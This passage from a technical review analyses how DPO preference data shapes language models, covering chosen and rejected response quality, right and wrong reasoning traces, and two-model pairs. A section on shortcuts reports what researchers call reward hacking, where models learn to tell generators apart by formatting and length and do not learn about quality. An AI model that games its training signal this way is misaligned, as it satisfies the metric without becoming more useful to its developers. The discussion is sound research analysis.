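where $\nabla_h$ is the gradient of that log-probability. The change is zero only if the two inner products are equal. Training on "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely even though "Yes" was in neither response.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, use a model of DPO that includes this effect. Each response has a list of fixed features $\phi(x,y)$, and training adjusts only a vector of weights $v$:

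$$\pi_v(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(v^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

Each pair pushes $v$ in the direction $\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$. Responses whose features align with this difference gain probability, whether or not they appear in the data. Suppose the task is to write code that finds the largest number in a list, and the chosen response does this correctly. If the rejected code finds the smallest number, the model learns to look for the largest. If the rejected code looks for the largest but never returns less than zero, the model learns only that this limit is wrong, because both responses look for the largest.

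Suppose the number of headings is the only feature in the heading experiment. Each pair with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one increases $v$, and nothing in the loss makes the increase stop. If the reference model has a Poisson mean of 5.9, the trained model has a mean of $5.9\,e^{v}$, which reaches 81 when $v$ is about 2.6. Pairs with equal numbers of headings leave $v$ at zero, and reversed pairs lower it. This agrees with the direction of every DPO result in that experiment, but it does not explain why the model stopped at 81, since a suitable $v$ can produce any positive mean.

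### Rejected responses from the current model

Pan and colleagues show in their third theoretical result that one form of online DPO is close to SFT on the chosen responses. In this form, the chosen responses stay fixed, while the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model as it trains.

The reason is that a model's log-probability gradients average to zero over its own samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

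At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the terms for the rejected responses cancel on average. What remains is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. Later the weights differ from pair to pair, but replacing the sigmoid with a straight line near zero gives

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(L_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

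The researchers say this holds when beta is small. More exactly, it holds when beta times the margin is small. A small beta does not guarantee this, because it also allows larger margins. When the product reaches 1, the weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.27.

For the rejected terms to cancel, the rejected responses must also be an unfiltered sample. Pang and colleagues used only solutions with wrong answers as rejected responses, so the rejected terms would not cancel in their case. This fits their finding that DPO with an SFT term did better than SFT alone.

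For unfiltered samples, chosen quality does act as something like a ceiling. Setting $\pi_l$ equal to the trained model in the ratio formula gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_w(y \mid x)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

The trained model falls between the reference model and the chosen responses, and is close to the chosen responses when beta is small. For example, if the chosen responses average 3 headings, the reference model averages 5.9 and beta is 0.1, the trained model averages about 3.2. The rejected responses change along with the model during training, so the contrast between chosen and rejected responses no longer pushes the model far beyond the chosen ones.

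Pan and colleagues tested the prediction using the best responses as the chosen ones. The table also shows their result for ordinary DPO with the worst responses as the rejected ones. All the results are on UltraFeedback.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 79.5 | 74.1 |
| Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 79.7 | 74.5 |
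| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 80.4 | 77.4 |

Online DPO and SFT gave similar results, as the theory predicts. But the last row is a partial exception to the claim that rejected responses matter little. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT on the chosen responses alone did nearly as well as DPO with the worst responses rejected. On MMLU, TruthfulQA and IFEval, DPO scored 3.2, 5.1 and 3.3 points higher. Imitating the chosen responses seems to account for most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, while the other benchmarks benefit more from the contrast with rejected ones. The comparison is rough because SFT used twice the learning rate.

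### How this fits with the results from weak pairs

Curci and colleagues noted that their results conflict with those of the study of weak pairs. This conflict is easier to examine than most because both studies trained the same model. Their evaluations still differed. The untrained model scored 62.1 on MMLU in one study and 66.1 in the other, so the table gives the change from each study's starting score.

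| Benchmark | Pan and colleagues, low over worst | Pan and colleagues, best over worst | Geng and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | Geng and colleagues, Qwen 3B over 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +13.1 | +23.8 | +3.6 | +23.9 |
| TruthfulQA | +9.3 | +15.4 | +5.3 | +10.9 |
| GSM8K | +2.5 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +7.4 |
| IFEval | +2.2 | +3.1 | +1.2 | +7.3 |
| MMLU | −0.7 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +3.3 |

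On AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark where chosen quality seemed to matter most, training on the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B matched the gain from Pan and colleagues' best responses. The trained model scored twice as high as Qwen 3B, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the quality of the chosen responses caps the trained model's performance.

Pan and colleagues' own low-over-worst pairs also improved the model in some respects. On UltraFeedback, they raised every score except MMLU. On Open Assistant 2, they raised three scores slightly but lowered MMLU by 0.9 points and IFEval by 7.8. Low-quality chosen responses can therefore help, but not reliably.

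Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues used one learning rate and a beta of 0.1 for every dataset. Geng and colleagues tuned the settings for each dataset and used a beta of 5 or 10 in their length-adjusted loss. Their Qwen 3B responses averaged 709 tokens, so those values are roughly equivalent to a beta between 0.007 and 0.014 in the standard loss. A smaller beta gives the model more room to move beyond the chosen responses. Tuning can also improve results on a dataset that does badly with standard settings.

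The studies may also have covered different ranges of quality. Geng and colleagues found that better chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the trained model's own, and added little after that. Pan and colleagues' lower tiers may have been below that level, because some of UltraFeedback's responses come from older models. Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that the gains level off. Their best-over-worst pairs, with a chosen score of −0.93, gave nearly the same results on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K as the dataset with a chosen score of −2.98, and were clearly better only on AlpacaEval 2.

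The same may be true of the gap, because Geng and colleagues found that widening it stopped helping beyond a certain point. The narrowest average gap in Pan and colleagues' datasets was 1.34 points. If their reward scores behave like Bradley-Terry rewards, the chosen response would be preferred about 79% of the time at that gap, so all their datasets may have had enough contrast. They acknowledge that DPO has little to learn from when the chosen and rejected responses are nearly identical.

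The choice of benchmarks also affects the conclusions. Pan and colleagues emphasise AlpacaEval 2, which makes up only one-eleventh of the average that Geng and colleagues report. Replacing high-quality chosen responses with the best ones added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. That gain alone would raise an 11-benchmark average by only 0.5 points, so a large effect in the first study could barely show in the second.

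The results support a narrower claim than either study's main one. DPO needs a clear contrast between chosen and rejected responses, and chosen responses far below the model's own level limit its gains. Once the contrast and the chosen responses are both adequate, better chosen responses help mainly with open-ended requests. The exact thresholds remain unknown, partly because one study measured quality with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o's five-point ratings. Pan and colleagues also do not report how their reward model scored the starting model's own answers, which would have let them test whether chosen quality matters less once it passes the model's own level.

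## Pairs of reasoning traces with right and wrong answers

Reward models and LLM judges measure quality only roughly, but in mathematics a program can check the final answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such checks to study what makes up the quality gap between chosen and rejected reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. They found that DPO slightly improved a strong reasoning model even when the chosen trace ended in a wrong answer and the rejected one in a right answer.

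### Gaps between models and gaps within pairs

Lee and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "delta". The generator-level gap is the difference in capability between the model that writes the chosen responses and the model that writes the rejected ones. The pair-level gap, which they call the sample-level delta, is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. A strong and a weak model may both solve an easy problem, which leaves little or no pair-level gap in correctness. One model can also answer the same problem correctly once and wrongly the next time, which gives a pair-level gap with no generator-level gap.

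They measured pair-level gaps by checking final answers and by having an LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120b, rate each trace from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- **Factuality:** the trace uses the values and conditions given in the problem.
- **Strategy coherence:** the overall plan suits the problem.
- **Step coherence:** each step follows from the one before.
- **Computational precision:** the arithmetic and signs are right.
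- **Signal-to-noise:** the trace contains little repetition or digression.

The trained model was Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, and the training problems came from a public mathematics dataset.

### Unchecked weak pairs against checked strong ones

In the first experiment, one dataset contained pairs of traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, with a right answer chosen over a wrong one. In the other, traces from s1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, were chosen over traces from its 3-billion-parameter version, and nobody checked the answers. DPO on either dataset improved Nemotron-8B by a similar amount. SFT on the chosen traces alone improved the model when they came from DeepSeek-R1 and made it worse when they came from s1-7B.

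This is a clearer case of learning from worse responses than the Qwen 3B pairs, where the model that wrote the chosen responses outperformed Tülu on most benchmarks. s1-7B averages 51.4% on the study's seven mathematics benchmarks, while Nemotron-8B averages 71.1%. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, they score 18.5% and 61.0% respectively. s1-7B scores higher only on GSM8K.

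The quality of the chosen responses may still matter despite the equal results, because two differences between the sets of pairs may have offset each other. The DeepSeek-R1 pairs had far better chosen responses but no generator-level gap, since one model wrote both sides. The s1 pairs had worse chosen responses but a wide generator-level gap.

### Stronger models for the chosen side

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and tried six chosen models. The table gives each chosen model's own average on the mathematics benchmarks and the average pair-level gap on two of the judge's scales.

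| Chosen model | Own maths average | Gap in step coherence | Gap in signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 51.4 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 61.7 | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 70.5 | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B | 71.1 | 2.01 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 72.5 | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 74.0 | 2.08 | 1.34 |

Using better models to generate the chosen traces made little difference to the trained model's mathematics scores. Its scores on science questions and programming, which were not in the training data, rose more steadily. Lee and colleagues suggest that Nemotron-8B was already too good at mathematics to gain much. They attribute the other gains to the wider pair-level gaps.

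That attribution is uncertain because, as in Pan and colleagues' tiers, the chosen responses improved along with the gap. The judged gaps also barely change near the top of the table. Moving from Nemotron-8B to Nemotron-49B adds only 0.07 to the gap in step coherence, although the smaller model scores 57.7% and the larger one 77.0% on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. If the trained model benefits from that move, much of the reason is probably something the judge's five scales don't measure.

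### All four combinations of right and wrong

Lee and colleagues isolated correctness by sampling every response from Nemotron-4B, which removes the generator-level gap. They built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems and trained Nemotron-8B on each. The untrained model's STEM score below is the average of its scores on MMLU-Pro and TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mathematics | STEM |
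|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 71.1 | 56.65 |
| Right | Wrong | 73.0 | 57.26 |
| Right | Right | 71.9 to 73.0 | 56.72 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9 | 57.09 |
| Wrong | Right | 71.9 to 73.0 | 56.63 |

The usual arrangement, in which right answers are preferred to wrong ones, did best in both columns. But all four datasets raised the mathematics score, including the one that taught the model to prefer wrong answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to the gain but is not the main factor, and that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning.

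The second conclusion does not follow from this experiment. A trace with a wrong answer usually contains worse reasoning than one with a right answer, so in wrong-over-right pairs the preferred trace should usually have the worse reasoning. If reasoning quality drove the gains, training on these pairs should have made the model worse.

The DPO gradient makes the result stranger still. Swapping the labels on a pair turns the first training step from $C(\nabla_w - \nabla_l)$ into exactly its opposite. For small changes, whatever accuracy one dataset adds, its mirror image should take away. Suppose the right-over-wrong and wrong-over-right datasets contained the same pairs with the labels swapped, and write $G$ for the gain from each. The part of the gain that depends on the direction of the labels, and the part that does not, are then

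$$\frac{G_{\mathrm{right>wrong}} - G_{\mathrm{wrong>right}}}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{G_{\mathrm{right>wrong}} + G_{\mathrm{wrong>right}}}{2}$$

In mathematics, the first gain is 1.9 points and the second is between 0.8 and 1.9. Preferring right answers therefore accounts for at most 0.55 points, and at least 1.35 points would have appeared whether the right or the wrong answers were labelled as preferred. On the STEM tests, each of these two parts is about 0.3 points.

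The shared part may come from the growing confidence that Ren and Sutherland observed during DPO, which could arise whichever response is labelled "rejected". Lee and colleagues sampled test answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so a more confident model would make fewer random mistakes. Comparing the models' answers without random sampling would test this.

Noise is another possibility. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that scores on small mathematics tests can vary by several points between runs of the same model, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 samples per problem on the three smallest tests but used one on the others. If each of the seven scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation of their average would be about 0.4 points.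 Noise of that size could explain the 0.8-point gain from wrong-over-wrong pairs but is unlikely to explain the 1.9-point gain.

The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run. If they chose it by its scores on the test benchmarks, trained models had several chances at a good score, while the untrained model had one. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the best of five equally good checkpoints would score almost 0.5 points too high on average.

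Reinforcement learning has produced similarly puzzling results. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the result mainly to test problems in the model's earlier training data. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards gave steady gains, and rewarding the opposite of the right answer made performance collapse. Wrong-over-right DPO pairs would need a similar test on new problems to establish that they are useful.

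The experiment shows that a modest amount of DPO on pairs whose chosen answers are wrong does not necessarily damage a strong model. It used only 3,500 problems and a very low learning rate, so it provides little evidence about the effects of longer training.

### Selecting pairs by step coherence

Another test by Lee and colleagues gave better evidence about reasoning quality. They took the pairs in which s1-32B's response was preferred to s1-3B's, ranked them by the gap in scores on each of the judge's five scales, and trained on the top 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000.

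On the four harder mathematics benchmarks, training on all 16,500 pairs raised the model's average score from 56.4% to about 60%. Every subset of 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of that score, and subsets of 1,000 produced as much as 2.3 points of the 3.6-point gain. Step coherence was the most reliable basis for selecting pairs, with the best or nearly the best results across most subset sizes and types of test.

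The case for step coherence in particular is weak, because 87.1% of the top 1,000 pairs by step coherence were also in the top 1,000 by strategy coherence. The comparison also lacks a random set of 5,000 pairs. Returns diminish as the dataset grows, so a random third of the data might have done nearly as well.

Selecting pairs with wide gaps in score also does not separate relative from absolute quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, a gap of 4 requires a chosen trace that scores 5 and a rejected one that scores 1, so the pairs with the widest gaps tend to have the best chosen traces as well as the worst rejected ones.

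*Hint Tuning* (2026) offers some support for the idea that a trace with a wrong answer can still teach sound reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on all 1,000 collected traces gave a score of 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 43.3% when using only the 421 traces with correct answers. But the full set was more than twice as large, and the difference in scores is only two problems on a 30-problem test.

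### Pairs in which both answers are wrong

On hard problems, developers may have no right answer to choose. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Varying Shades of Wrong*. They removed every correct response and trained Llama-3-8B to prefer less wrong answers to more wrong ones. In finding the shortest path through a network, for instance, a path slightly longer than the best one was less wrong than a much longer one.

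Across four tasks, such pairs raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average. Right-over-wrong pairs raised it by up to 13.4 points on the three tasks where the researchers tried them, so correctness mattered much more for Llama-3-8B than for Nemotron-8B. Llama-3-8B had far more room to improve, as it initially solved only 14.2% of the path problems.

More accurate labels did not reliably lead to larger gains. Labels based on the true degree of error raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points. GPT-4o's labels were right for about 71% of pairs, but they raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points when Yao and colleagues kept only the 10% of pairs with the widest gaps in GPT-4o's scores. This suggests that a wide gap can make up for some wrong labels, although the test sets had only about 40 to 60 questions each.

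*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, the study that merges add-on weights trained on different model families, checked its labels against known answers. It used GSM8K problems for reasoning and MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, for training models to use a search engine. As in the study of weak pairs, the larger model in each family wrote the chosen responses. Exactly one answer was right in only 18% to 24% of pairs. In those pairs, the larger model was right about 66% of the time in reasoning and 85% to 89% of the time in search.

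The paper states that both answers were wrong in most pairs. This is plausible for the search data, because the best chosen model, Search-R1 7B, scores only 26.4 on MuSiQue, which implies that both answers were wrong in roughly 70% of its pairs. It is hard to believe for the reasoning data, because the paper also reports that the chosen models solve 74% to 84% of GSM8K problems. Either both answers were usually right, or the exact-match check rejected correct answers in an unexpected format.

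All seven families of pairs improved Qwen3-8B on average. The best family raised its reasoning score from 72.5 to 77.2, and merging the weights of models trained on three families raised it to 79.3. Training on all three datasets together raised it to only 74.9.

An eighth family, ZeroSearch, consists of models that learn to search with a language model in place of a search engine. Training Qwen3-8B on pairs that ranked the 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch model's outputs above the 3-billion-parameter model's lowered its score on MuSiQue by 1.3 points of F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The researchers suspect that the two sizes were trained on simulated searches of different difficulty and so learned different behaviours, in which case the larger model would not simply be a better version of the smaller one. They saw a similar failure with SSRL, another method that trains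 models without a real search engine.

The drop is weak evidence that the contrast itself did harm. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the merged models' MuSiQue scores varied by more than 3 points. The search experiments also used ORPO, a related method that includes an SFT term on the chosen responses, because DPO had made the model break the required output format more often. SFT alone on the responses of a weaker Qwen model lowered the MuSiQue score by 3.1 points, so imitation could have caused the drop.

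### Using an answer checker

Checked pairs are still the safest choice where they exist. Right-over-wrong pairs gave the best result in both columns of the four-way test and the largest average gain for Yao and colleagues. But each pair requires a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight attempts will include a right answer only about 15% of the time. A developer who keeps only checked pairs will therefore discard most of the problems the model most needs to learn to solve.

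For those problems, pairs of wrong answers that clearly differ in quality are a reasonable supplement, as are pairs that match a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. *Olmo 3* took the second approach without checking whether the chosen answers were right. DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 69.6% to 74.6% on the 2024 AIME and from 57.6% to 62.7% on the 2025 AIME, but lowered it from 94.4% to 92.4% on the easier MATH benchmark. Repeated evaluations typically varied by about half a point on the 2024 AIME and a quarter of a point on MATH, so these changes don't look like evaluation noise. A developer using unchecked pairs should test the trained model on easy problems as well as hard ones.

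## Pairs drawn from only two models

Geng and colleagues improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT by pairing a larger model's responses with a smaller one's, without a judge, and *Olmo 3* adopted the method. Curci and colleagues tried the same method on seven other models. It usually helped much less than judged pairs, and it made some models worse. They think this is because one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, so the trained model can lower its loss just by learning to tell the two models apart.

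### How a habit predicts the label

Call any property that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points, a habit. Let $p_w$ be the share of chosen responses with the habit and $p_l$ the share of rejected ones. Suppose someone has to guess which response in a pair is the chosen one, knowing only which of the two have the habit, and flips a coin when both or neither do. The guess is right with probability

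$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_w - p_l|$$

For example, suppose the larger model always supplies the chosen response, and uses bullet points in 80% of its responses while the smaller one uses them in 30%. Only the chosen response has bullet points in 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one has them in 6%. In the other 38%, both or neither have them. Picking the response with bullet points, and guessing at random when that doesn't separate the two, would identify the chosen response in 56% plus 19%, or 75%, of pairs.

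Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because it doesn't change how often each model uses features such as bullet points. Even if both models use bullet points equally often overall, bullet points can still predict the label within each subject, for example if the larger model uses more of them in code and the smaller one uses more in mathematics.

The formula applies equally to useful properties. If the larger model solves 80% of problems and the smaller one 30%, correctness identifies the chosen response 75% of the time, the same as bullet points. If a perfect judge relabelled the same pairs, choosing the right answer when only one is right and picking at random otherwise, correctness would predict the label 81% of the time. If bullet points are unrelated to correctness within each model's responses, their accuracy would fall to 62.5%, because a quarter of the chosen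 responses would now come from the smaller model.

Drawing responses from many models further weakens the link between a model's habit and the label, because a model that writes the chosen response in one pair may write the rejected one in another. But if the better models share a habit, such as writing longer answers, it will still predict the label.

### How a habit widens the margin

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use the same kind of model as Cai and colleagues, in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. They divide the features into core ones, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which do not. The margin is then a sum of two parts:

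$$m = v_c^\top \Delta\phi_c + v_s^\top \Delta\phi_s$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and $v$ contains the weights that training has added. The loss depends only on the sum, so it is the same whether a given margin comes from correctness or from bullet points.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains that the model starts learning a difference in habit rates at the first gradient step. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the average first step changes the habit's weight by $\eta\beta(p_w - p_l)/2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

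If the model in the example learned only about bullet points, it would minimise its loss by matching the odds of 56 to 6. This requires a reward difference of about 2.2, or a margin of 22 with beta at 0.1, whenever only the chosen response has bullet points. The average loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.46 although the model had learned nothing about quality. The gradient weight on those pairs would also fall from 0.5 to about 0.1, so the model would learn little from any real difference in quality between the two responses. A margin that grows quickly can therefore be a sign that the model is learning about formatting instead of quality.

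Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features, with each response equally likely to be labelled the winner. If the model already gives both the same implicit reward, the tie has no effect on average. Otherwise, it pushes the model to give them equal rewards. The researchers found that ties with the largest margins were the most useful, so a developer can use fewer ties and get a similar benefit.

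### Results for seven trained models

Curci and colleagues started from a preference dataset designed for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model. Its responses came from many models, and an LLM judge had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from five pairs of models, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred. Each run used 128,000 response pairs. The table gives the change in OLMo2-1B-SFT's scores, in percentage points.

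| Source of pairs | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | +7.79 | +4.53 | +0.60 | +6.29 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.24 | +1.10 | −0.80 | +1.29 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +1.08 | +1.59 | −1.20 | +1.21 | +0.67 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.60 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −1.32 | −0.37 | −1.40 | −0.45 | −0.88 |
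| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −1.08 | −0.37 | −1.60 | +0.91 | −0.53 |

Training on the five two-model sets lowered the average score by 0.14 points, so most of them did little harm, but the model also learned very little from them. The change was small partly because high learning rates badly damaged models trained on these sets, so the researchers extended their search to much lower rates, at which a model changes less.

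In the three sets that lowered the average, the rejected responses came from models that were much better at mathematics than the trained model. OLMo2-1B-SFT scored 51.9% on GSM8K, while the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B scored 67.5% and Gemma 2 9B scored 79.5%. Training on these pairs may have made good behaviour less likely, as Geng and colleagues suspected when Tülu got worse on pairs from the largest Qwen models. But rejected responses from a stronger model don't always make the trained model worse. Qwen2 1.5B scored only 53.4% on GSM8K, yet it improved more on the OLMo 2 32B-over-1B pairs than on any other two-model set.

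The next table shows the average changes over seven benchmarks for the four other models that the researchers trained on all five sets. The last column gives results for a more varied dataset with no judge.

| Trained model | Many models, with a judge | Average of two-model sets | Best two-model set | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 |
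| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 |

Judged pairs were clearly better than two-model pairs for the first three models. Mistral gained little from any dataset, and it did slightly better with its best two-model set, from Gemma 2, than with the judged one.

The researchers trained two more models on only the Qwen3 4B-over-0.6B pairs. Aya 23 8B gained 0.76 points, compared with 1.77 from judged pairs. Qwen1.5 7B lost 2.99 points, whereas it had gained 1.14 from judged pairs. That loss may exaggerate the problem, because this early experiment did not include the lower learning rates.

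### Evidence that the models learned shortcuts

Length is the easiest habit to measure. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, but in only 55% of the judged pairs. In the two OLMo sets, it was longer less than half the time. One of these, the OLMo 2 32B-over-1B set, gave the best average gain of the five two-model sets across the four models in the second table. That gain was 0.95 points, compared with 2.54 for the judged pairs, so length can explain at most part of the shortfall.

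To look for other shortcuts, Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features of responses to GSM8K problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and the markers around a final answer. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses using only these features. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for one of the OLMo sets and 100% for another two-model set.

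The label can therefore be predicted almost perfectly from formatting alone, at least for one kind of problem. The classifier results cover only two-model sets, so they do not show how much less predictable the label is from formatting in the judged data. Such differences between models seem to be common. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell two models from the same family apart with up to 85.5% accuracy, and most pairs from different families with over 90%.

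The training curves also fit the explanation. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, was about 27% higher for the two-model sets than for the other kind of data, even though benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking because the quality difference was the same in both kinds of data.

However, only the prompts were the same. Responses from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B probably differ more in quality than two judged responses do, which would make the pairs easier to rank even without a shortcut. A model could also learn to avoid faults of the 0.6B model that it rarely has itself, which would widen the margin without raising its scores. To show that habits caused the shortfall, the researchers would have to remove them from the data and retrain, which they considered impractical for such a varied dataset.

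### Adding generators without a judge

They tested whether more varied sources would help. They sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and a coding test. For each prompt, they drew the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. This improved on the average two-model set for three of the four trained models, though the gains were well below those from judged pairs.

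The improvement came almost entirely from IFEval. Qwen1.5 4B, for example, gained 9.11 points on that test but lost an average of 0.89 on the other six. Across all four trained models, the average gain on tests other than IFEval was 0.08 points with nine generators and 0.24 with two. The nine-model dataset changed the quality gap as well as the number of sources, sometimes pairing Gemma 2 27B, which scored 77% on IFEval, with Qwen2 0.5B, which scored 16%.

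A dataset that mixed responses from models already used in the two-model sets gives a cleaner comparison. It beat the average two-model set by about 0.2 points, so more variety seems to help a little. But most of the original data's advantage probably came from the judge or other differences between the datasets.

Combining several two-model sets can be worse than using the best one. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, training on pairs from three model families together gave a smaller gain than training on the best family's pairs alone, and training on them one after another left the model worse than before. In every pair, the preferred response still came from the larger model of a family, so any traits that larger models share would not have cancelled out.

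### Why the earlier two-model pairs worked

Geng and colleagues had matched the results of judged data using two-model pairs, including for OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger relative of OLMo2-1B-SFT. Their pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B raised the 7B model's scores on IFEval, TruthfulQA, MATH and GSM8K by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 7.0 for the original judged data. The 1B model lost an average of 0.14 points on nearly the same four tests, so the choice of benchmarks does not explain the disagreement.

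The loss does not explain it either, because both studies divided each log-ratio by the response's length. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the recipe that Geng and colleagues adapted, compared this length-normalised DPO with standard DPO and SimPO and found that only the length-normalised version improved on the starting model overall. Dividing by length makes the loss compare gains per token, but it does not change which response is longer, so length can still predict the label.

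Model size is a more plausible explanation, but it is hard to separate from earlier training. Geng and colleagues had their main successes with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that had been through SFT but not preference training. Curci and colleagues also trained models of that size, but theirs were released chat models, which may have had less left to learn. Their only SFT checkpoint had 1 billion parameters.

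The sources of the responses differed too. Curci and colleagues did not try preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the combination that had worked best. Models close in size may share more tendencies, which would cancel when their responses are compared, but this is not guaranteed. Gemma 2 27B is only three times the size of Gemma 2 9B, yet their pairs had the strongest length bias.

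The amount of training may also matter. Curci and colleagues used 128,000 pairs in every run, while *Olmo 3* reports tuning the number. Its scores with size-based pairs on AlpacaEval 2 and a logic test stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and more data sometimes lowered them. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT on the same two-model data, with several dataset sizes, would distinguish between these explanations.

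### Two-model pairs in the Olmo 3 recipe

*Olmo 3* provides the best evidence that two-model pairs can work in a full training recipe. For the reasoning model, the developers built pairs from 200,000 prompts, using Qwen3 32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones. They filtered the chosen responses for unsuitable topics and mentions of other models' identities. They didn't filter the rejected responses, because mistakes there could provide useful contrast.

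DPO on pairs drawn from only two models improved the model, whereas SFT on the chosen responses made it worse. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, after which the model averaged 74.1 with DPO and 71.9 without it. This suggests that DPO taught the model more than superficial habits, although the comparison used one evaluation run.

The developers combined two-model pairs with judged pairs for the version without lengthy reasoning. The table gives the average over nine benchmarks and the three individual scores that best show how the two kinds of data differ.

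| Pairs | Average | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 |
| Size-based | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Judged | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

The two kinds of pairs were about equally good overall, but size-based pairs were better for mathematics and judged pairs for following instructions. Using both kept most of each advantage. However, more than two-thirds of the improvement over using size-based pairs alone came from BIG-Bench Hard, and without that test the average rose by only about 1 point.

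The size-based pairs lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points, and adding judged pairs recovered nearly all of the loss. IFEval was also the test that improved most when Curci and colleagues used more varied generators. A model that copies one writer's formatting regardless of the request could well get worse at following precise instructions, though neither study tested this directly.

Using a judge did not remove the length bias in the *Olmo 3* data. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, compared with 564 tokens for size-based pairs. The developers therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat data. This limit lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the model did better after reinforcement learning.

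Poor results with two-model pairs can also come from the training setup. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Accuracy at first fell below that of the SFT model, apparently because of a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. DPO changed the top expert for 54% of tokens with this mechanism on, and for 5% with it off. Turning it off let the developers use the same pairs without reducing the model's reasoning ability.

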